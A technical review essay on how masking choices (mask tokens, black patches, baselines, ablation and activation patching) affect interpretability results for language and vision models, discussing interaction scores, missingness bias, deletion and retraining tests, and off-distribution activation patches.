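Several recent studies use interaction scores to describe how language models reason. An AND interaction contributes to the output only if all its words are visible, and its score is m(S). An OR interaction contributes if at least one of its words is visible. Researchers calculate both kinds by splitting each masked output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that leaves few large scores.

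The alarm program "x₁ or x₂" shows why OR scores are useful alongside AND scores. With a zero baseline and both sensors reading 1, reproducing the program's four outputs with AND scores alone takes two single effects of 1 and an interaction of −1. A single OR interaction of +1 reproduces the same outputs. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the kind of score used as well as on the fill. With both kinds, n words have about 2ⁿ⁺¹ scores but only 2ⁿ masked outputs, so the outputs do not determine the scores without a preference for simplicity.

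Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, applied this method to 50 open language models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators, then compared the interactions behind the log odds of the correct answer. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the score of the group "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the score of the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

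Qin and colleagues found that larger groups of words had less stable scores, and concluded that language models represent complex patterns unstably. The way the scores are calculated may explain part of this. The AND score of a group of k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ masked outputs. If a change of format shifted each masked output independently by a typical amount s, the score of a pair would typically shift by 2s and that of a nine-word group by about 23s. Small fluctuations in the responses to masked questions could therefore produce the instability, even if the model used no complex pattern to process the full question.

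*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked interactions during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example answers. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Later training mostly added new interactions of the same kind, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

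They mask a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. Fine-tuning can change how the model responds to that vector without changing how it responds to ordinary text, so some of the lost and added interactions may be changes in how the model handles masks. But the overfitting interpretation has some independent support. The new interactions appeared as the gap between training and test loss widened, and that gap does not depend on masking.

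### Better estimates of the same quantity

The number of masked inputs doubles with every additional word, so much recent work aims to estimate interactions from fewer model runs. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce an estimator called ProxySHAP. It runs the model on a sample of masked inputs and trains a set of decision trees to predict the output from a list of which inputs were visible. The trees serve as a proxy, because their interactions can be calculated exactly and quickly. The method relies on the identity

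interactions of v = interactions of the proxy + interactions of (v − proxy)

The last term corrects for the proxy's errors, but it must be estimated from the same limited sample. Thies and colleagues found that the correction improves scores for single inputs and often for pairs, but can worsen scores for larger groups. They recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier estimators.

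Those errors are distances from the exact interactions of v. For the product at (2, 1), a perfect estimator would return 2, 2.9 or −1.6, depending on which fill produced v. A better estimator reduces sampling noise but does not change the effect of the fill. It may even make a misleading score look more trustworthy, because the score varies less between runs.

### Giving lightly masked inputs more weight

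FIXLIP, a method for models that score how well a caption matches an image, tries to limit the effect of unrealistic inputs. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, approximate the masked outputs with a constant, a score for each word and image patch, and a score for each pair. The scores minimise

Σ p^|M| (1 − p)^(n−|M|) (v(M) − v̂(M))²

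where M is the set of visible words and patches, n is their total number and v̂(M) is the approximation. The weights are the probabilities of each mask if every word or patch is visible with probability p. Setting p above 0.5 gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, which Baniecki and colleagues expect to be closer to the training distribution.

The weighting worked as designed in tests on CLIP, a widely used image–text model. Setting p = 0.7 gave better predictions when up to half of the input was masked, and p = 0.3 gave better ones when more was masked.

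But the number of hidden inputs is only a rough guide to how unusual an input is, since replacing just the birth year can make a loan applicant unusual. The smaller version of CLIP divides an image into 49 patches. At p = 0.7, about 15 of them are blank on average, and the chance that none is blank is about one in 40 million. Changing p doesn't affect the interaction in our product of two inputs. With a zero baseline, the interaction is 2 whatever the weights, because a constant, two single scores and a pair score fit the four outputs exactly.

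With three or more inputs, p also changes the estimand. The pair score is the average interaction of the pair when every other input is visible with probability p:

pair score = m({1, 2}) + p · m({1, 2, 3})

for a model with three inputs. If the pair's own score is −1 and the three-way score is 2, the result is −0.4 at p = 0.3 and +0.4 at p = 0.7. Neither is wrong, but a report that gives the sign without p is incomplete.

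Baniecki and colleagues also tested explanations against an outside reference by combining four pictures into one image and checking whether each object's name interacted positively with its own picture and negatively with the others. With all four objects named, FIXLIP scored 0.85 out of 1 at p = 0.7, compared with 0.37 for ordinary Shapley values. This shows that masking can recover sensible associations between words and image regions. Favouring lightly masked inputs contributed little, since FIXLIP scored 0.83 when it weighted all masks equally (p = 0.5) and 0.86 with Shapley interactions, which weight masks by size in a different way.

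### Mask tokens in models trained without them

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that filling the hidden parts of an image with zeros, average values or a blur can distort it. For text, they replace each hidden word with a mask token and say that this removes the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

A mask token would be a reasonable starting point for BERT, which learned to fill in masked words. Qin and colleagues studied Llama, Qwen, Mistral and similar models, which learn to predict the next word, and chose a token to serve as the mask in each one. Using a token as a mask does not make it neutral. If it hardly ever occurred in training, the data did little to determine the model's response to it, and if it occurred often, it has a meaning of its own.

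Heavy masking is also a problem, even for a model that knows the mask token. The question about animals that do not lay eggs has 13 words that can be masked, including the four answers, and therefore 8,192 masked versions. Only 92 of them hide two words or fewer. The AND score of "lay" and "eggs" compares versions in which the other 11 words are all masked. Both Qin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues consider the interactions of small groups the most reliable, yet the AND scores of small groups come from the most heavily masked text. Stable scores show that the model responds consistently to such text, but not that it uses the two words in the same way when it reads the whole question.

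In an example from Fumagalli and colleagues, a sentiment model rated the review "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the whole review masked, it still returned 0.54. They attribute the second score to a bias towards positive reviews, but it could equally be a reaction to the masking. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

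Qin and colleagues' main robustness tests vary the threshold for counting an interaction as large, the type of task and the changes to the prompt. Repeating the analysis with a different mask token would test their claim more directly. If the signs of the main interactions changed, the interactions would reflect the choice of token as much as the model.

### Matching every masked output

The second common claim is that interactions must be faithful because they reproduce the model's output for every possible mask. Qin and colleagues prove this match and conclude that interactions are the "detailed inference patterns" of the model's internal logic. Zhang and colleagues also present the match as a guarantee of fidelity.

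The proof is correct, but a complete set of interaction scores would match even random outputs. In the product example, baseline, interventional and conditional interactions each reproduce their own value function perfectly, yet they disagree about the sign. A perfect match therefore doesn't establish whether the inputs interact positively or negatively.

Sparsity is better evidence, because a table of random numbers would not be sparse. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced the masked outputs, so the models' responses to masked text have a fairly simple structure. But each of the four alarm programs also has a short list of scores that matches every masked output, and the lists differ even though the programs agree on all past readings. So neither a perfect match nor a short list shows that the interactions describe ordinary use.

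A test based on masked outputs favours methods fitted to masked outputs, and a high score on it may not carry over to other tasks. FIXLIP is fitted to masked outputs, while XCLIP calculates interactions from gradients. In the tests of FIXLIP, XCLIP was poor at predicting which masked inputs would keep a high similarity score, but it was better than FIXLIP at linking words to the right pictures when an image contained two or more named objects.

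One can test whether the interactions describe how the model reads ordinary text by comparing their predictions with its output on such text. In the question about eggs, the interactions predict an output for the version with "NOT" masked. Deleting the word instead leaves a normal sentence, "Which one of these animals does lay eggs?" If the model's output for that sentence were far from the prediction, the interactions would have failed on an ordinary sentence, however well they reproduced the outputs for all 8,192 masked versions.

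## What black patches and deleted words do to neural networks

A mask can change a neural network's answer even when the evidence for that answer is still visible. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a classifier correctly finds a tumor in a complete brain scan. Blacking out parts of the scan that do not contain the tumor changes its answer to "healthy". An attribution method that uses this masked scan will give tumor-free regions credit for the tumor diagnosis.

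Researchers call this missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by the masking itself rather than the loss of information. In the brain scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when Sridhar and colleagues did not mask the central patches, where tumors are most likely.

Lost information is not the most likely explanation, because the same classifier recognised the tumor from another selection of patches that included only some of the relevant ones. Healthy tissue can still be informative, for example if a classifier compares the two halves of the brain.

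### Measuring the shift

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. Let q(c) be the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p(c) the share of clean inputs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) ln[q(c)/p(c)], summed over all classes c

It is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model calls half of the clean scans healthy, but 90% of the masked ones. The divergence is then

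0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

A perfect model can get almost the same result by responding properly to missing information. Suppose 70% of a clinic's patients are healthy and the mask hides the whole scan. The best guess for every patient is then "healthy", so the share of "healthy" predictions rises from 70% to 100%, and the divergence is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36.

The measure can also miss serious errors. If tumors and healthy brains were equally common, a model that labeled every masked tumor as healthy and every masked healthy brain as a tumor would have a divergence of zero, because the share of scans given each label would not change. The divergence is therefore most useful when the masks leave the evidence visible, as in the tumor scan.

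### Black patches and dropped patches

Much of the early evidence comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which compared two kinds of image classifier on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the whole image, so every position has to contain something, and Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches they wanted to hide. The second, ViT-S, is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each into a token that includes its position. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so they dropped the tokens of the hidden patches.

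With half of the patches blacked out at random, ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the grid of black squares resembles. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. The transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original.

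Patches filled with the dataset's mean color or with random colors had effects on ResNet similar to those of black patches, so the color black was not the main cause. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but people could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over, so blurring does not really hide a patch's content.

This comparison changes both the network and the way of hiding patches. Jain and colleagues therefore also blacked out patches for the transformer. Its bias was much smaller than ResNet's but larger than when they dropped the tokens, so both the network and the way of hiding patches affect the bias.

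Jain and colleagues then examined the effect on LIME, which hides random selections of patches (1,000 selections in this case) and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches are visible. The linear model's weights are the attributions. They repeated this with eight fill colors and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colors. For ResNet, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. For the transformer with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because no fill color was involved, so the agreement does not show that the explanations are right.

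### Medical models in 2026

Transformers are not immune. The classifier that missed the tumor is a vision transformer, and Sridhar and colleagues masked its scans with black patches. Before testing MCal, their correction for the bias, they measured it on eight medical datasets:

- For brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue images, they blacked out up to 15 of every 16 patches.
- For two sets of medical exam questions, they gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct text in which the string "UNKWORDS" replaced up to nine-tenths of the words.
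- For three tables of patient data, they used XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, and replaced up to nine-tenths of the values with averages.

Missingness bias appeared with all three kinds of data. In the tables, leaving values out instead of replacing them did not always reduce the bias. XGBoost has a built-in option for missing values, which sends such cases down a default branch at each split. On two of the three tables, this option increased the bias, in one case from about 0.10 to 0.21. If the training data have no gaps, the model cannot learn from them which branch is the better default.

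The results for exam questions are harder to interpret because the classes are the answer letters. With nine-tenths of the words hidden, a model often has to guess, and always guessing A works as well as any other strategy. If the model's answers to the full questions are spread evenly over four letters, always guessing A produces a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39. A high divergence may therefore mean only that too few words were left to answer the question.

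### Accidents of training

Hase and colleagues object that scores from unfamiliar inputs depend on chance factors in training, such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect a different kind of information from them.

To find out which fills are most disruptive, they trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each. The models either judged the sentiment of film reviews or decided how the meanings of two sentences are related. They then hid the same randomly chosen words in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or blocked the model's attention to the hidden words. On the reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deleted words than with the best method, and BERT's was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors.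 Averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words was often the worst method, and regularly lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

Since the hidden words were the same, these gaps must come from what replaced them. But accuracy is a poor measure of how familiar an input is to the model. Replacing "dull" with "great" in "The film was dull" produces an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. The model may then label it positive, which is correct for the new sentence but counts as an error against the original label.

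The experiment also does not measure how much a word's score varies from seed to seed. The argument that it varies is based on examples such as the BERT model trained on single words, and on the known sensitivity of neural networks to their seeds. This argument is convincing as a warning, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each model and masking method.

### Why deletion tests cannot settle the matter

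When explanations disagree, researchers often compare them with a deletion test. They remove the inputs that each explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence falls. They rate an explanation as better if removing its top-ranked inputs causes a larger fall.

The test has the same problem because it also uses masks. In the earlier example of "It never fails", changing the mask token moved the output for "It [mask] fails" from −0.6 to −0.1. The table shows the results of masking the top-ranked word with each token.

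| | First mask token | Second mask token |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of "never" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of "fails" | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Fall in output when "never" is masked | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Fall in output when "fails" is masked | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The explanation computed with the first token ranks "never" highest, and the one computed with the second ranks "fails" highest. Each scores higher than the other on the test that uses its own token. These results don't help us decide which word matters more in the unmasked review.

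If the bias is strong enough, a deletion test cannot detect a useless explanation. Jain and colleagues tested four LIME explanations on a ResNet: one for the ResNet itself, one for a ResNet trained with another seed, one for the vision transformer, and a random one. Masking the top-ranked patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate in all four cases. When they tested the transformer by dropping tokens, its own explanation did best, followed by the one for a transformer trained with another seed.

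A method can also do well in such tests by searching for masks that have a large effect. Hase and colleagues used a test that keeps only the top-ranked words, between 5% and 50% of the text, and measures how much confidence the model loses. One of their methods, which tried many random selections and kept the best, beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On one dataset, their most effective search found selections that made the model about 21 points more confident than the full text did. Those words are enough to produce the answer, but they may not be the reason the model gave it when it read the full text.

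The results also depend on whether the model was trained on masked inputs. On a set of yes/no questions, removing the words found by random search lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models and by 32 points in models that had also trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find masks that push confidence to an extreme.

### Retraining after removal

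Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to make the masked images familiar by training a new model on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50%, with the average color.
3. Train a new network of the same type from scratch on the altered images.
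4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

ResNet-50 classified 77% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on images altered this way reached 64%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task.

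Surprisingly, three common methods did worse in the test than choosing pixels at random, including Integrated Gradients, which moves the image gradually from a baseline to its actual values and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both combine the attributions for several noisy copies of the image.

But retraining also changes what ROAR measures. Take the earlier alarm program that reads only the first of two sensors that always agree. If we remove the first sensor's readings and train a new program, the new program can use the second sensor and work perfectly. The first sensor would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original program depends on it completely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide each other's importance and that the retrained model is not the one being explained.

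An artificial dataset they used to validate ROAR shows the same change of question. It has 16 inputs, given by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is nonzero for just four inputs, so only those four contain information about the label. All 16 inputs contain the shared noise η, in proportions set by d, plus a little extra noise ε.

Hooker and colleagues removed inputs according to what they regard as the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

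However, the original model did use those 12 inputs. The noise η is much larger than the signal z/10, so a good linear model has to cancel it, and the uninformative inputs help because they contain η without the signal. Statisticians call such inputs suppressors. Without them, the original model can no longer cancel the noise, but a retrained model can by combining the remaining four inputs differently. The ranking is therefore a bad guide to which inputs are informative about the label, but not to which inputs the original model relied on.

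### Blurred explanations and negative scores

ROAR can also favor explanations for reasons unrelated to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from bird photographs. With half of each image gone, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% if they formed a single rectangle, even though neither pattern contains any information about a model. Scattered gaps do less damage because neighboring pixels are similar. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well on ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects.

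Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of existing methods. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it cannot add information about the model. They correctly conclude that a better result does not prove that an explanation is more informative. However, the improvement may be legitimate, because averaging neighboring scores can reduce noise and so produce a better ranking from the same information. The comparison of random pixels and rectangles is clearer evidence of a flaw in the test.

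*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, identifies another problem. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image, where they can reveal the class.

Suppose a model distinguishes cats from foxes. In its training data, 40 of 100 cats and 80 of 100 foxes have orange fur. Orange fur is evidence for "fox", so it gets a positive score in pictures of foxes and a negative score in pictures of cats. ROAR therefore removes it from the foxes and leaves it on the cats. In the altered images, only cats have orange fur, so a retrained network can use it to identify those cats with certainty. Accuracy stays high, and the explanation method looks bad even though its scores were right.

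One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had already tried squaring the scores, which produces the same ranking, and it moved the three common methods from below random to slightly above it. Negative scores therefore explain why those methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so that a good explanation preserves accuracy. They also briefly train the existing network further instead of fully retraining it. Their fastest version adjusts only the final layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

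With these changes, Integrated Gradients ranked first in all three of Cai and colleagues' small image tests. They see this as support for the new tests because they expected that result from theory. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because such tests are meant to check whether methods work as well as their theory suggests. The tests also replace removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give it an advantage over methods without a baseline.

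On a larger transformer, SwinT, however, Integrated Gradients did no better than random, whether Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels or removed them. They suspect the method rather than the test, and illustrate one possible cause with the function (x₁ − x₂)². At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero because the output stays at zero as they increase together. Yet setting either input alone to 0 would raise the output to 1. Cai and colleagues have not shown that this weakness caused the failure on SwinT.

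### Informative or merely conspicuous

All these tests try to judge explanations without knowing what the model relies on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, instead controlled what it could learn. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

- **Confounded:** 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the class.
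- **Balanced:** half of each class had it, so it was no clue.
- **No watermark:** the networks never saw it in training.

The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark as a clue. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. That chance was 92% on confounded test images but 79% on balanced ones, where the watermark was misleading as often as helpful.

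If attributions reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 in all three groups for images with the watermark, and about 1 for the same images without it. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%.

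One study concludes that the scores mainly reflect visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges. A second study, using pictures of animals and vehicles, supports this. For four of the five methods, brightening a picture raised the score for lightness and darkening it lowered the score, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

Part of this salience is really an effect of the baseline. Integrated Gradients computes

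score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average effect of a small change in pixel i along the path from b to x

A baseline of zero normally means black, so the bright pixels of a watermark are far from it and tend to get high scores. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the color code reversed, so that zero meant white. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well. But with Gradient SHAP, a related method that also used a zero baseline, the watermark lowered the scores of the area it covered. The same happened with Integrated Gradients in the networks trained on images with watermarks. The two methods that still gave the watermark higher scores seem to respond more to edges.

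The experiment covers only one type of network and five methods that trace gradients or relevance back through the network, all with default settings. It does not include LIME or other methods that hide patches, so it cannot show how strongly salience affects them.

A high score for an uninformative watermark can also describe the network correctly. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it. The networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse on images that had them, falling from 90% to 87% on the balanced test set, so the watermark affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the scores. If some of the watermark's pixels push a network towards "dog" and others push it equally towards "cat", the watermark looks important even though its total effect is zero.

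Their paired images would allow a more direct check. For each photograph, one can measure how much removing the watermark changes the output and compare that change with the sum of the signed scores of the watermark's pixels. The networks trained on confounded or balanced data have seen many images with and without the watermark, so this would be a deletion test without an unfamiliar mask.

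## Masking activations inside a network

Researchers also mask activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and output. They change the activations of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between the tokens of a text), and watch the output to find out what the component does. They call this ablation when they want to disable the component, and activation patching when they copy in an activation from another input. Later layers still take the component's activations as input, so the choice of fill matters here too.

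### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Let A(x) be a component's activation on the input x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists the common replacements for A(x), several of which researchers first used on inputs.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Matching way to fill in a hidden input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Baseline of zero |
| Mean ablation | Average of A over many inputs | Baseline equal to the mean |
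| Resample ablation | A(x′) for a random input x′ | Interventional |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(x′) for an edited copy x′ of x | Roughly conditional |

The last match is only approximate, because researchers design the edit by hand instead of drawing it from a distribution. An edited copy of a prompt might change only the names, so the new activation is consistent with most of what the rest of the network has computed, as a conditional fill would be.

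Setting activations to zero and setting them to their mean can lead to opposite conclusions about their importance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examines a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Setting them to zero ruined the models' ability to predict text, while setting them to their mean changed almost nothing. The models rely on these activations being large, which explains the first result. The second follows because the activations barely vary between inputs, so they carry little information about any particular text.

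Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or respond in a way they never did in training.

To separate the damage caused by losing information from the damage caused by the replacement value, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that harmed the model's predictions least. They tested GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. No constant contains information about the prompt, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from their replacement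 values.

These figures may overstate spoofing because the search could find a constant that triggers a backup mechanism the network does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks. Spoofing can also occur without activations outside the training distribution, since a resampled activation may make GPT-2 process the prompt as an ordinary prompt about other people.

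Li and Janson also doubt that "out of distribution" is a useful description inside a network. The other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's activation, so nearly every replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Li and Janson think it matters more whether later layers respond differently to the new combination.

### How far altered activations move

Grant and colleagues use a circle to show how a patch can leave the natural range. If the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is well outside the disc, at a distance of √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the center. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. The continuous ANOVA results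 assume that a model's inputs fill such a box.

The proof shows that some patches leave the natural range, but not how common this is. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three popular methods on Llama language models:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two groups' average activations, to move an activation from one group towards the other.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands, and then reconstruct the activation from them.
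- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns which directions among the activations encode a variable, such as whether a noun is plural, and swaps the values along those directions between two inputs.

The earth mover's distance is the average distance the points of one set have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther by this measure from natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

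In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far activations reconstructed by sparse autoencoders are from natural ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the distance between reconstructed and natural activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two natural samples.

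### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An experiment can still be valid when it creates activations far from those the network naturally produces. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute. In an invented example, later layers use only the sign of an activation b, which is about 1 when another activation a is low and about 3 when a is high. Copying b = 1 into a case with a high a creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output does not change because b is still positive.

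A pernicious divergence wakes a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues' example has four activations, h₁ to h₄, that feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. In all four cases u₃ is zero.

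The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now u₃ is 0.5 and the other units are zero. The network gives the intended answer, "A", but for the wrong reason, since no natural case uses u₃. Adding the same difference to the other class-B activation produces "A" for the right reason, through u₁, which a natural class-A case does use.

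Grant and colleagues point out that the false success disappears if one first moves the altered activation to the nearest point between the two class-A activations, which is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). But the units add up to zero there, so the network does not classify this average as class A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is also a reason to be cautious about mean ablation.

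A newly active pathway can also have effects that the experimenter does not see. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can produce a third answer, "C". Natural cases switch to "C" only when the signal exceeds 1.25, but the patched case switches at 0.75. An experimenter who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would miss this change.

### Training patches to stay close

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS:

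total loss = DAS loss + ε × [½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)]

Here ĥ is the altered activation, and h* is the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the two, and ε sets its weight. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful. On an artificial classification task, training with only a version of the penalty cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting directions also worked better on classes absent from training.

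The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say it does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values. The Llama dataset contained few of these, so the researchers had to generate more. Because h* is an average, it may be as unnatural as the class-A average in the small network.

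### Looking for hidden pathways in real models

Grant and colleagues left open how to recognise a pernicious divergence. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations did not reliably separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored the wrong-mechanism success as more unusual in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the model's choice.

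This result counts against the rule in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training. The library labels a patch pernicious if the activation is far from its usual distribution and the patch has a noticeable effect. That rule would also flag a patch whose activation is far from that distribution but which works through the model's normal mechanism.

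DAS readily found the planted pathways. When these pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the he/she task depended mainly on them. But in unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this version's successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons.

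The low figure is reassuring only about pathways in which single neurons leave their normal range. The same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases of that kind, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual. It examines each neuron separately, so it can miss unusual combinations, just as checking birth and graduation dates separately can miss a graduation dated before the birth.

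### SHAP scores against steering

Researchers also apply attribution methods to internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features predict the effects of changing those features. It uses film reviews and the layer 7 activations of GPT-2 Small.

They first trained two probes, small models that predict a review's sentiment from the features. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the last token, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

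The table shows rank correlations across 116 features. Importance compares the sizes of the scores and effects, while direction also includes their signs.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The two SHAP correlations for importance were statistically significant, and the two for direction were not. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

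### What causes the gap

Unnatural activations are not needed to explain the missing direction in the linear case. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP score over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe with weight wⱼ on feature j, that average is

wⱼ × (mean of feature j in the 2,000 reviews − mean in 100 background reviews)

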